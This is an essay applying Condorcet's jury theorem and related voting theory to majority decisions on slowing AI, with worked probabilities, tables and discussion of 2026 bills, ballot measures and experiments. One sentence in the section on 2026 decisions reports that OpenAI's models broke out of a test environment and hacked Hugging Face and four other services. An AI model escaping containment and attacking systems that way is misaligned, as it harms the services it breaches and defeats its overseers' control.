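# Shared Interests and Distributive Conflict in Decisions to Slow AI

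## What does Condorcet's jury theorem assume about voters' interests?

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter judges independently and is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and the probability that it is right approaches certainty as the group grows. The French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the theorem in 1785. Political theorists have used it to argue that large democratic bodies make good decisions as well as fair ones.

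The theorem can be applied to proposals for slowing artificial intelligence (AI), which legislators, companies and voters now face. Slowing AI covers any decision to delay the building or release of more capable AI, from a short pause to a lasting ban. A large majority for or against such a proposal is evidence that the majority is right only if the same option is correct for everyone who votes. That may not be the case, because people stand to gain and lose from AI very unevenly.

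### The theorem and its numbers

Suppose that n people vote, where n is odd, and that the option with more votes wins. Each person votes for the correct option with the same probability p, which is that person's competence. The probability of a correct majority is then

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking k voters out of n. Take three voters with competence 0.55. All three are right with probability 0.166 and exactly two are right with probability 0.408, so the majority is right with probability of about 0.575. That is a small gain over a single voter.

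Larger groups gain much more. Among 101 voters with competence 0.55, the expected number of correct votes is between 55 and 56, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer votes are correct, which is roughly one standard deviation below the expected number, so the probability of a correct majority is about 0.84. Among 1,001 voters, the expected number is about 551 and the standard deviation about 16. The majority is then wrong only if the number of correct votes is more than three standard deviations below the expected number, so the probability of a correct majority is above 0.999.

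How fast the probability rises depends heavily on competence, as List and Goodin (2001) showed in *Epistemic Democracy* with calculations for competence levels of 0.51 and 0.60. The table lists their figures alongside the formula's results for 0.45 and 0.55.

| Competence | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.16 | below 0.001 |
| 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
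| 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.84 | above 0.999 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 | nearly 1 |

The top row shows that the result reverses when competence is below one half. Every added pair of voters then makes a correct majority less likely, so the best jury has one member, as MathWorld's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem* notes. Condorcet knew this, and he believed only prejudice could explain why a voter would do worse than a coin toss.

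Most criticism of the theorem targets its assumptions of independence and competence. Voters read the same news and hear the same experts, so when one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a repaired version in which voters share evidence that is more often helpful than misleading. Larger groups still do better in this version, but they never become infallible, because even a huge electorate cannot outperform its members' shared evidence. That is a serious limit for AI, where the shared evidence is thin and much of it comes from the companies concerned. However, it limits how well people find the correct option and leaves open whether one exists.

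### Common interest

*13 theorems in search of truth*, by Grofman, Owen and Feld, lists five assumptions behind the simplest form of the theorem: independent votes, equal competence, simple majority rule, even prior odds, and exactly two alternatives of which only one is correct, "or equivalently" better. The last assumption leaves open whom the alternative is better for, and an option can be better for one person and worse for another. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems*, "correct" must have an objective sense that does not vary from voter to voter. In their example, the 2016 British referendum on European Union membership, a voter could reasonably give different answers to whether membership is better and whether it is better for the United Kingdom. The introduction to *Are two better than one* states that the theorem justifies broad participation when all voters have the same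 objective and differ only in their judgment of how to reach it.

A little notation makes the condition exact. Let s stand for a possible state of the facts, for instance that a given AI system is safe or that it is not. Let u_i(slow, s) be the benefit to person i if the community slows AI and the facts are s, and u_i(continue, s) the benefit if it does not. The difference is

d_i(s) = u_i(slow, s) − u_i(continue, s).

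Voters have a common interest if, for every state s, d_i(s) has the same sign for every voter i. The sign may change from one state to another. For example, slowing might be best for everyone if the system is dangerous and worst for everyone if it is safe. Voters are in distributive conflict if, in the actual state, d_i(s) is positive for some of them and negative for others.

Under this definition, two people have a common interest as long as both gain, even if one gains a thousand times as much as the other. They can still disagree strongly because they hold different beliefs about s. Common interest differs from distributive conflict in what would happen if everyone learned the facts. People who vote for their own benefit would become unanimous under common interest, but would keep voting against each other under distributive conflict, perhaps with more conviction.

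A criminal jury comes close to the ideal case. The defendant either committed the crime or did not, and all twelve jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. This is partly by design, because the defendant, who gains from an acquittal whether guilty or innocent, has no vote.

A tax, by contrast, can divide voters' interests. A town might vote on a tax of $300 per household to pay for a bus network. If the network works, households that ride the bus get $800 in benefits and households that drive get $100, through lighter traffic, so after the tax riders gain $500 and drivers lose $200. If it fails, every household loses $300. A driver who votes for his own benefit therefore votes no whatever he believes about the buses, and his vote carries no information about whether they will work. If the drivers' benefit were $400 instead, they would also gain, by $100, and all households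 would share an interest in finding out whether the network would succeed.

Condorcet's jury theorem requires voters to try to answer the same question, but it does not strictly require them to have a common interest. If each voter asks what is good for themselves, the right answer is the same for everyone only if their interests align. Voters with conflicting interests can still pool what they know if they set their own stakes aside and ask what is best for the whole community by a shared impartial standard, but this requires much more of them.

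### Rousseau's general will and the exchange of 1989

The idea that a vote can discover a common good is older than the theorem. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a political community has a general will, directed at the interests its members share. In his account, citizens vote by giving their opinion of what the general will is, and those in the minority learn that they were mistaken. In 1988 the political scientists Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld proposed using Condorcet's theorem to interpret Rousseau's view, arguing that the majority deserves trust because many independent judgments rarely go wrong together. The philosophers David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron responded a year later in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), which includes a reply by Grofman and Feld.

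The historical link is doubtful. Estlund observes that Rousseau could not have learned of Condorcet's ideas through their mutual friend d'Alembert before 1765, three years after *The Social Contract* appeared, so any influence probably ran from Rousseau to Condorcet. *Voting the General Will* (2008) traces Rousseau's voting rules to older writers on natural law, especially Samuel Pufendorf, and finds both moral and accuracy-based reasons for them. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* raises a more damaging objection, that the general will is whatever the majority's opinion makes it, so there is no independent standard by which the majority could be right or wrong. If so, the theorem cannot be used to defend Rousseau. The 1989 dispute still matters because it is about what question voters must be asking themselves for a majority to count as evidence.

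Rousseau wanted to keep factions, such as parties and cliques, out of the assembly. Grofman and Feld explained that if thirty people follow one leader, the assembly in effect loses twenty-nine voters, and smaller groups are less reliable. Estlund thought this missed the main problem. A faction whose members settle their position by an internal majority vote might even raise their competence, if they were all asking what is good for the whole society. But members of Rousseau's factions judge whether a measure is in the faction's common interest, while other citizens judge whether it is in the common interest of everyone. A ballot does not show which judgment the voter made. When voters address different issues, Estlund concludes, "there is no pooling of wisdom." Rousseau had similarly said that a man who sells his vote errs by "answering a different question from the one he was asked."

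Figures in Grofman and Feld's reply support Estlund's emphasis. If nine voters each have competence 0.6, their simple majority is right with probability 0.733. Dividing them into three blocs of three, each voting as its own majority decides, lowers that probability by less than two percentage points. If five of them form a faction that controls the outcome, the probability falls to 0.683. These losses are modest. Far more harm can result if voters answer a question other than what serves the whole society's interest, because the theorem then gives no assurance about that interest. Grofman and Feld accept this point and add that even a majority faction's interests need not coincide with those of the larger society.

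Waldron thinks interpreters exaggerate the gap between the general good and the interests of individuals. Rousseau's general will is supposed to aim at a good that serves each citizen, so a citizen who consults personal interest may still be asking the right question. On this reading, a competent voter follows the parts of his interest that match everyone else's rather than the parts that clash. Selfish voting then counts as low competence in the theorem, and if it pushes average competence below one half, a large electorate becomes reliably wrong. Waldron finds Rousseau pessimistic here, since people in a big country have trouble seeing what they gain from the "continual privations good laws impose." Condorcet's remedy was to limit popular votes among an unenlightened people to security, liberty and property, where he believed direct personal interest would enlighten everyone.

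In Waldron's account, personal interest and the general good coincide only where there is a good common to all. The drivers in the bus example judge their interests correctly. The tax would not benefit them, so greater competence would not change their judgment.

Grofman and Feld think it is plausible but incomplete to define the public interest as what individuals' interests have in common. The present members of a society may not be the only people who count, and they cite Edmund Burke's description of society as a contract among the living, the dead and those not yet born. People can also judge a system of rules by its abstract properties instead of by its consequences for themselves, which Grofman and Feld take to be the central idea of John Rawls's theory of justice. They agree with Rousseau that the general will may exist only for a narrow class of choices, those that are universal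 in character, and they endorse Brian Barry's remark that, for Rousseau, the general will cannot operate on a matter that affects only some people. They say they are not making the "absurd claim" that individuals' interests never conflict, and they grant that much of ordinary government consists in reconciling conflicting preferences.

For AI, counting the unborn and judging by impartial rules both broaden what a "correct" decision could mean, but the restriction to universal matters would exclude any choice with concentrated winners and losers. Estlund also used Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to question whether conflicting interests yield any common good to discover.

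### Decisions to slow AI in 2026

Several such decisions are on record from 2026 alone. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, but Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covers systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill has not become law. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders will try again in January with a Senate majority behind him.

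Companies have also slowed themselves. OpenAI halted some training for two weeks in the summer after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When OpenAI announced this in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was still on hold. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, to test the safeguards and the models' behavior, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

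Ballot measures in the November midterm elections came closest to Condorcet's setting, since a senator's bill and a company's pause are not majority votes by the people they affect. American voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Data centers supply the computing power that AI needs, so the measures bear on its pace. But a voter worried about electricity bills and a voter worried about human extinction could have cast the same ballot for unrelated reasons. Estlund's warning therefore applies, because the tally does not show that they answered the same question.

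Sanders has made two kinds of argument for slowing AI, which the theorem would treat differently. He presents the ban on superintelligence as protection against a danger to everyone and to the future of humanity. One aim of his earlier bill for a moratorium on new data centers is that the economic gains of AI go to workers and "not just the wealthy owners of Big Tech," according to his Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). If the danger is shared and large enough, workers and owners may have the same correct option, and a well-informed majority would be good evidence of what it is. But if who is better off depends on how the gains are divided, they may have different correct options, and learning more about AI would not change that. Which of these describes the choice to slow AI for workers and companies, for the old and the young, for rival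 countries, and for people not yet born? Where their interests do conflict, can compensation or an impartial standard still give them all the same correct option?

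## What does a majority vote reveal when groups have different interests?

Suppose slowing AI would make some voters better off and the rest worse off, and everyone votes for the option they believe is better for themselves. No option is then correct for the whole electorate, but each group has an option that is correct for its members, who may be good or bad at recognizing it. Two voters from different groups can therefore cast opposite votes and both be right.

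### The vote share in a divided electorate

Let m be the fraction of voters who are better off with slowing, and p the probability that each of them recognizes this. The remaining voters are better off without slowing, and each of them recognizes that with probability q. Votes for slowing come from members of the first group who judge their interest correctly and from members of the second group who misjudge theirs. The expected share for slowing is therefore

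S = mp + (1 − m)(1 − q).

If people vote independently, the actual share in a large electorate will be very close to S, so slowing wins if S is above one half. That condition can be rearranged as

m(p − ½) > (1 − m)(q − ½).

A group's strength in a majority vote is its size multiplied by how much better than a coin toss its members are at identifying their own interest. A small group can defeat a larger one if its members know their own interest much better.

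When the two groups are equally competent, so that p = q, the formula simplifies to

S − ½ = (2m − 1)(p − ½).

The term 2m − 1 is positive if slowing benefits more than half of the voters and negative if it benefits fewer than half. Slowing wins in the first case, and loses in the second, exactly when p exceeds one half. A large electorate therefore chooses the majority interest, the option that is better for more than half of the people concerned, as long as voters are more likely than not to recognize what is good for them.

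If slowing benefits 60% of voters and everyone has competence 0.6, slowing receives 52% of the vote on average: 36% from correct votes in the larger group and 16% from mistaken votes in the smaller group. The majority interest prevails much less securely than a correct option would in a united electorate. When 101 voters with this competence share an interest, the majority is right with probability 0.98. If 61 of the 101 benefit from slowing and 40 do not, slowing wins only about two times in three. With 1,001 voters, that probability rises to about 0.90.

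Now suppose the larger group has competence 0.55 and the smaller group 0.9. Slowing gets 33% of the vote from the larger group and 4% from the smaller, so it loses badly with 37%, although it would benefit most voters. The 63% against it includes 27 percentage points from people voting against their own interest. To win against this minority, the larger group would need competence above about 0.77.

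### Miller's extension of the theorem

According to *Epistemic Network Injustice* (Spiekermann 2020), the political scientist Nicholas Miller was the first to let different voters have different correct options. He did so in *Information, Electorates, and Democracy* (1986), a book chapter on extensions of Condorcet's theorem. Miller counts a vote as successful if it produces the result that would have occurred had every voter known their own interest. Condorcet's mathematics then applies to the majority interest, as the equal-competence case above illustrates.

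Miller's standard is weaker than Condorcet's because it counts how many people gain but ignores how much each person gains or loses. A measure that gives 60 people $100 each and costs 40 people $1,000 each is in the majority interest, even though the total losses are more than six times the total gains.

The standard also depends on who belongs to the electorate, and the jury theorem cannot settle whose interests should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems requires that the correct option not depend on which group makes the decision, how its members deliberate or how they combine their votes. The majority interest does not depend on deliberation or on how votes are combined, but it does depend on the group. If slowing AI benefits 600 voters and harms 400, slowing is in the majority interest. If 300 more people whom it harms gain the vote, continuing becomes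 the majority interest, although nothing about AI has changed.

### Pooling information within a group

The 37% result depends on a majority whose members barely know their own interest. Goodin and Spiekermann (2014), in *Epistemic Solidarity as a Political Strategy*, describe how such a majority could do better. They imagine a small group called the Elites and a larger, less competent group called the Masses, for whom opposite options are correct. Without coordination, the Masses can make many mistakes and still win because of their numbers. If they outnumber the Elites five to one and the Elites have competence 0.7, the Masses need competence above 0.54 to win in a large electorate.

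If they fall short, they can practice what Goodin and Spiekermann call epistemic solidarity. Before the public vote, the Masses hold a preliminary ballot among themselves. Each member votes independently and sincerely on which option is better for the Masses, and all of them then commit to voting for the winner in the public vote. Condorcet's theorem applies to the preliminary ballot because all the voters share the same interest. If one hundred members each have a 0.55 chance of being right, the ballot picks the option that is better for them with probability 0.84. Members who voted for the losing side still have a reason to keep the commitment, because the group's judgment is far more reliable than their own. Goodin and Spiekermann also expect social norms to discourage strategic voting.

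They calculate the outcomes for 100 members of the Masses and 21 Elites of competence 0.7. If the Masses have competence 0.51, their option wins 28% of the time without a preliminary ballot and 58% of the time with one. At competence 0.55, the ballot raises their chances from 56% to 84%. The higher figures are the probabilities that the Masses choose the right option in the preliminary ballot, because a bloc of 100 always outvotes 21 people, however competent the Elites are. But at competence 0.51, the Masses choose the wrong option in the ballot 42% of the time, and all 100 members then vote against their own interest.

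The Elites can also hold a preliminary ballot, and may find it easier because they are better connected. If only the Elites hold one, and the Masses have competence 0.55, the chance that the Masses' option wins falls from 56% to 16%. The Elites need enough members for this to work. With 11 instead of 21, the Masses' option wins 51% of the time.

In large populations, preliminary ballots are almost certain to find the right answer, so the result of the main vote depends on which groups hold one. Goodin and Spiekermann consider 200,000 Elites with competence 0.7 and one million members of the Masses with competence 0.51. The table shows the expected votes.

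| Who holds a preliminary ballot | Votes for the Masses' option | Votes for the Elites' option |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 570,000 | 630,000 |
| Elites only | 510,000 | 690,000 |
| Masses only | 1,060,000 | 140,000 |
| Both groups | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |

The Masses can win even if few of them pool their information. If none of the Elites pool, a little over 6% of the Masses is enough. If 80% of the Elites pool, about 16% of the Masses must. These low thresholds depend on the numbers in the example, and with other numbers nearly all of the Masses might have to pool.

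They also depend on people in the same group making mistakes independently. If the same misleading news reaches all of the Masses and pushes their competence below one half, a large preliminary ballot will almost certainly pick the wrong option.

### When people misjudge which group they belong to

A preliminary ballot helps only if the people voting in it share an interest. A trade union holding one on a proposed pause in AI development could include a translator whose work AI can do and an electrician who wires data centers. The pause might help the translator and hurt the electrician. People who are unsure which group shares their interests can skip the preliminary ballot and vote on their own judgment, or join the group that seems most likely to share them.

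Goodin and Spiekermann simulate the second choice by giving each person some probability of identifying their own group correctly. When both groups hold preliminary ballots and are equally good at identifying their members, the Masses do better as that probability rises. When only the Elites hold a preliminary ballot, some confusion about membership can help the Elites. In a simulation with competence 0.8 for the Elites and 0.6 for the Masses, the Elites do best when people identify their group correctly about 85% of the time. On average, 15 of the 100 Masses then join the Elites' ballot by mistake, while about 3 of the 21 Elites miss it. The true Elites usually win that ballot, and the 15 Masses who joined it are committed to voting for the Elites' option.

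The Masses can lose nearly all of their advantage even if both groups pool. If the Masses identify their group correctly only 60% of the time, while the Elites do so about 95% of the time, around 40 of the Masses join some 20 Elites, and the two blocs are almost equal in size. With competence of 0.55 for the Masses and 0.7 for the Elites, the Masses' chance of winning falls to nearly one half. Goodin and Spiekermann consider this case extreme because it requires the Elites to be so good at recognizing one another.

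Spiekermann points out that agreement on a proposal is weak evidence that two people share interests, since they may have opposite interests and one of them may be mistaken. He models voters as a network in which people listen to their contacts before voting. After each vote, they learn which option was better for them, and some cut ties with contacts. In the simplest version, everyone also learns which option was better for everyone else, and the two groups quickly separate.

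That kind of learning requires that people vote repeatedly and soon see the effects. A decision on slowing AI may meet neither condition. If voters approved a permanent ban on superintelligence, they would not see what the technology would have done for them, and there might be no second vote.

### What a margin shows

When everyone shares an interest, the margin of a vote measures how strong the evidence is. If h people vote for an option and k vote against it, and both options were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the probability that the majority is right is

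p^(h − k) / (p^(h − k) + (1 − p)^(h − k)).

Each vote for the option multiplies the odds in its favor by p/(1 − p), and each vote against it divides them by the same factor. Opposite votes cancel, so only the margin, h − k, matters. List (2004) points out in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that a vote of 507 to 493 is therefore stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. With competence 0.6, the two majorities are right with probability 0.997 and 0.992.

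This assumes that competence is known in advance. But a vote of 507 to 493 would suggest that the voters are close to guessing. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, treat competence as unknown and update their estimate after seeing the vote. The strength of the evidence then depends on both the size of the jury and the margin.

Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, also infer voters' competence from the result. If a large electorate splits 60 to 40 on a question with one correct answer, the average voter's chance of being right must be about 0.6 or about 0.4. Anyone who trusts their fellow citizens will find the higher figure more plausible, and a larger majority makes it easier to choose between the two. But they describe a case in which this reasoning would go wrong. In an electorate that is 90% white, 90%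 of voters vote the same way on a racially charged question. They may be 90% accurate about the truth, or they may be "100 percent accurate at tracking race."

Conflicting interests greatly widen the range of explanations. All of the following electorates would give slowing AI about 52% of the vote.

| Voters better off with slowing | Their competence | Competence of the other voters |
|---|---|---|
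| 100% | 0.52 | none |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 52% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0% | none | 0.48 |

Slowing benefits everyone in the first row and nobody in the last. The third electorate is perfectly informed, so the number of votes for slowing equals the number of voters who would benefit from it.

The same margin can also support different conclusions, depending on whether voters share an interest. Suppose that 1,000 people, drawn at random from a large population, vote 520 to 480 for slowing. If they share an interest and have competence 0.52, the formula gives a probability of 0.96 that slowing is better for all of them. If they have competence 0.6 and slowing is known to benefit either 60% or 40% of the population, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.96 that it benefits 60%. Slowing could still seriously harm the other 40%. Even the conclusion that it benefits 60%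 is unsafe if one group may be better informed than the other, as the fourth row of the table shows.

A large margin is more informative than a narrow one. Suppose at least half of each group recognizes its own interest and votes for it. Then at most half of the people whom slowing harms will vote for it by mistake, so the vote share for slowing, S, cannot exceed m + (1 − m)/2, where m is the share of voters who benefit. This means m is at least 2S − 1. A 90% vote for slowing would mean that it benefits at least 80% of voters, while a 52% vote would guarantee that it benefits only 4%. The tally alone would show that slowing benefits a majority only if more than 75% voted for it.

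Even a landslide proves little if the voters depend on one source of information. Goodin and Estlund's example is the Gulf of Tonkin resolution. They attribute the US Senate's almost unanimous vote for it to fabrications by President Johnson.

Changes in support over time could help distinguish a united electorate from a divided one. Suppose better information raises everyone's competence to 0.9. In the first electorate in the table, support for slowing would rise from 52% to 90%. In the second, it would reach only 58%, and it could never exceed 60% however much people learned. Support that stays near 50% is harder to interpret, because it may mean interests conflict or nobody has learned much.

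### What an outvoted minority can learn

Condorcet's theorem supports Rousseau's claim that outvoted citizens learn they were mistaken, if voters share interests and are competent. A large majority is then almost certainly right, so those who disagreed have good reason to change their minds.

In a divided electorate, many of the people who lose a vote have judged their own interest correctly. Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters benefit from slowing and 400 do not, and each voter has a 0.6 chance of judging their own interest correctly. Slowing wins by about 520 to 480, and 240 of the 480 who voted against it were right about their own interest. If competence rises to 0.9, slowing wins by about 580 to 420, and 360 of the 420 losers were right. Greater competence therefore makes it more likely that a given losing voter was right, the opposite of what one would expect from Rousseau's claim.

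Losing the vote may even support the original judgment of a voter in the smaller group. Suppose she votes against slowing AI, knowing which group she belongs to and that whatever benefits the other group harms hers. If both groups are equally competent, a victory for slowing is evidence that slowing is good for the larger group and therefore bad for her.

Rousseau could answer that the losing voter was mistaken about the general will, because she considered only her own interest when she was supposed to judge what the general will is. But the winners in this electorate also considered only their own interests. If the losers' votes are not judgments about the general will, neither are the winners', and counting them cannot show that the losers misjudged it.

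The winners can still tell the losers that every vote counted equally. If they have reason to think both groups were about equally competent, they can add that slowing probably benefits more people than it harms. A loser can accept both points and still be right that the decision made her worse off.

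## What happens when some people vote for themselves and others for the common good?

Most electorates probably contain some people who vote for what benefits them and others who vote for what they think benefits society. In *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff described how such an electorate can choose an option that benefits only a minority and that few voters believe is good for society. If slowing AI is better for most voters, it would win if everyone voted out of self-interest, but it could lose if some voted for the common good instead.

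### Wolff's example

Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* summarizes an example from Wolff in which option A benefits 40% of voters and option B benefits the other 60%. Wolff equates the common good with the majority interest, so B serves it. In both groups, 80% of people recognize this, and 20% wrongly believe that A serves the common good. Everyone in the smaller group votes for their own interest, which gives A 40% of the vote. Everyone in the larger group votes for the option they believe serves the common good. The mistaken 20% of that group give A another 12% of the total vote, so A wins with 52%.

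Suppose voters must choose between continuing AI development at its present pace and slowing it. Continuing benefits 40% of them, who own shares in AI companies or do work that AI makes more valuable. They vote to continue, although four-fifths of them believe that slowing would be better for society. The other 60% vote for what they think is best for society, but a fifth of them wrongly conclude that this is continuing. Slowing therefore loses with 48% of the vote, although it would benefit 60% of voters and 80% believe it serves the common good. If instead 40% benefited from slowing and voted for it, and a fifth of the others wrongly thought it best for society, slowing would win with 52% although the majority would benefit from continuing.

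The mistake does not have to be common. If a fraction a of voters benefit from the minority's option and vote for it, and a fraction e of the others wrongly believe that it serves the common good, it wins when

a + (1 − a)e > ½, or e > (½ − a)/(1 − a).

If the minority makes up 40% of voters, an error rate of 17% among the others is enough. A 45% minority needs an error rate of only 9%, but a 10% minority would need 44%.

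### Are mixed motives or mistakes to blame?

Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, accepts Wolff's arithmetic but argues that mixed motives do not cause the result. If everyone votes for themselves but a fifth of the larger group misjudge their own interest, the minority's option again gets 52%. In her view, Wolff's example shows only that voters who make mistakes can choose badly.

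She also gives a general argument that mixed motives are harmless. Her example starts with an electorate in which everyone votes for their own interest and judges it correctly, so that slowing wins 60 to 40. A voter in the larger group who switches to voting for the common good still votes for slowing, because it serves both. A voter in the smaller group who switches moves from continuing to slowing. Slowing therefore never loses a vote, however many people switch.

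The argument also covers voters who make mistakes, as long as all voters are equally likely to be right, whether they vote for themselves or for the common good. If all of Wolff's voters voted for themselves and were right 80% of the time, slowing would win with 56%. In Wolff's own example, however, the self-interested voters are always right about their interest, while the public-spirited voters are right about the common good only 80% of the time.

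Berndt Rasmussen is right that Wolff's result cannot occur without mistakes. But motives matter too. The table below shows this by keeping the voters' beliefs fixed and changing only what they vote for. In each row, everyone knows their own interest and 80% of each group are right about the common good.

| The 40% who gain from continuing vote for | The 60% who gain from slowing vote for | Vote for slowing |
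|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Themselves | 60% |
| The common good | The common good | 80% |
| The common good | Themselves | 92% |
| Themselves | The common good | 48% |

Slowing loses only in the last row, Wolff's case. It wins comfortably when everyone has the same motive, whether selfish or public-spirited. Berndt Rasmussen's all-selfish electorate reaches 52% for continuing only because she assumes the larger group has mistaken beliefs about its own interest. The larger group in Wolff's example has no such mistaken beliefs. Public spirit hurts the larger group if its members understand their own interests better than they understand the common good.

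When people vote on AI policy, they could easily find their own interests easier to judge than the common good. A person whose savings are in AI companies can see that a pause might cost them money. It is harder to judge whether a pause would be good for the country, because that depends on how dangerous AI is, what other countries would do and how much growth the country would give up. But many workers cannot tell whether AI will replace them or make them more productive. They might judge a danger to everyone more accurately than their own prospects, in which case voting for the common good would help them choose the option that is better for them.

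Neither Wolff's standard nor Miller's accounts for the size of gains and losses. In her thesis, Berndt Rasmussen defends a weighted majority rule, which gives each person votes in proportion to their stake. Under this rule, the measure that gives 60 people $100 each and costs 40 people $1,000 each would lose by 400 votes to 60. She shows that the rule always selects the option with the greater total benefit if people correctly judge and vote for either their own interest or the common good.

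The rule can fail when a generous voter ignores her own interest. Suppose continuing AI development would cost a translator $50,000 and bring each of the 399 other people in her town $100, or $39,900 in total. If people get one vote per $100 at stake, she has 500 votes and the others have 399 combined. If she votes for herself, slowing wins, which is the better result for the town in total. If she considers everyone's interest except her own, she votes to continue, and the town unanimously chooses an option that leaves it $10,100 worse off in total.

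### Evidence from California

Observing how people vote does not directly reveal their motives. Kendall and Matsusaka (2025), in *The Common Good and Voter Polarization*, try to infer them from pre-election polls on 168 California ballot propositions between 1986 and 2020. Their data contain 96,213 answers from 31,007 people. In their model, voter i values a policy k at

u_i(k) = −(k − θ_i)² + w_i · V(k).

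The first term measures how far the policy is from the voter's ideological ideal, θ_i. The second is a payoff, V(k), that affects all voters in the same direction, multiplied by the weight w_i that the voter gives it. Voters have imperfect information about V(k), as in Condorcet's theorem. Kendall and Matsusaka's example is a property tax that pays for levees. Voters may disagree about the tax because it costs some more than others, but they all value protection from floods.

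A proposition can win by a landslide either because voters see a large common benefit or because the alternative is ideologically extreme. Kendall and Matsusaka separate these explanations by assuming that propositions more often divide the electorate near its ideological center than at its extremes. If support rises or falls together across ideologies more than this assumption predicts, they attribute the shared movement to the common good.

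They estimate that 74% of voters give the common good significant weight. An earlier draft gave a range of 46% to 87%, according to the abstract published on Election Law Blog. Removing the common-good term would change the average voter's probability of supporting a proposition as much as moving that voter 63% of the way from the median Democrat to the median Republican. The average weight falls from 0.68 to 0.14 in a version of the model that assumes all voters with the same partisan leaning receive the same information. The lower weight is still statistically significant, but this version fits the data less well.

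Kendall and Matsusaka's common-good term includes both altruism and private benefits that everyone shares, so their estimates do not show that 74% of Californians vote like Wolff's public-spirited citizens. If every household faced the same risk of flooding, for example, purely selfish voters could produce the same pattern. The estimates also concern the benefits voters perceive, which may not be real.

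Voters do not see a common good in everything they vote on. Only 47% of the propositions were more likely than not to have a common-good component. The probability of having one averaged about 79% for seven water infrastructure bonds, but was lower for tax measures and for measures on which business groups spent at least $5 million. A proposition to slow AI could resemble a water bond if voters saw it as protection against a shared danger, or a measure with heavy business spending if they saw it as a fight over profits. Kendall and Matsusaka caution in ProMarket that their results come from one state and from issues that reached the ballot, so the weights may differ elsewhere.

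They estimate that, with other characteristics held constant, voters with incomes above $60,000 give the common good about a quarter of the weight that voters with incomes below $20,000 give it, and voters aged 65 and over give it about half the weight that voters under 40 do. If richer people gain more from rapid AI development, the people who benefit from continuing it would also be more likely to vote for themselves, as in Wolff's example.

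Elections for office are harder to interpret. Lovett reports in *Voter Motivation* that fewer than 20% of American voters mention any policy issue when researchers ask what they like about candidates. Many voters respond to the state of the national economy, but Lovett warns against treating this as altruism. A selfish voter could also use it to judge whether a government is competent.

### Experiments with a tempted majority

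An experimenter can avoid these ambiguities by deciding what each voter stands to gain. DeScioli, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Selfish and Cooperative Voting*, recruited people online and placed them in imaginary villages of six artisans and four farmers. Each village had to build a road north or south. The south road paid the artisans more, so they could enrich themselves at the farmers' expense. Participants became artisans or farmers at random, knew all the payoffs and received theirs in real money.

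The table gives payoffs in cents per person and the results when villages decided by majority vote.

| Experiment | North road (artisan / farmer) | South road (artisan / farmer) | Village total (north / south) | Artisans voting north | Farmers voting north |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 65 / 25 | 500 / 490 | 64% | 96% |
| 2 | 45 / 50 | 55 / 35 | 470 / 470 | 47% | 91% |
| 3 | 45 / 50 | 55 / 10 | 470 / 370 | 79% | 98% |

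The three experiments had 287, 421 and 412 participants, including people who chose under other decision rules. In the first, the north road paid everyone equally and produced a slightly larger total. The second removed both advantages, and the share of artisans who voted north fell from 64% to 47%. People with no stake in the decision still judged the north road better for society. In the third, the south road left the farmers with almost nothing, and 79% of artisans gave up ten cents each to prevent that.

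Artisans voted north less often than farmers in every experiment, so self-interest clearly mattered. If everyone had voted in their own interest, the south road would have won 60 to 40 each time, but with the observed voting rates it would lose each time in a large electorate with the same proportions.

DeScioli and colleagues also tested whether voting itself makes people more public-spirited. In some villages, a randomly drawn ballot decided the outcome instead of a majority. Artisans were about as generous under this lottery as in a vote. In the third experiment, 89% of artisans chose the north road when asked what they would do as the village's leader, compared with 76% in the lottery. Political party, ideology and stated support for equality predicted little or nothing about how participants chose.

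These results make it harder to infer people's interests from their votes. In an electorate that is 60% artisans, the third experiment's rates would give the north road about 87% of the vote. If at least half of each group voted in their own interest, a share that high would mean the north road benefited at least 73% of voters, but it benefits only 40%. The public-spirited artisans chose the road with the larger total payoff, even though most voters would have been better off with the other one.

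The artisans risked only 10 or 15 cents, and they knew exactly what the farmers would lose. DeScioli and colleagues cite research that found similar levels of cooperation when stakes were 5 to 25 times larger, but a career is worth far more than that. They also suggest that hostility between groups might make voters more selfish. An office worker deciding whether to support a pause in AI development would have to guess everyone's payoffs, including their own.

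### American opinion on the pace of AI

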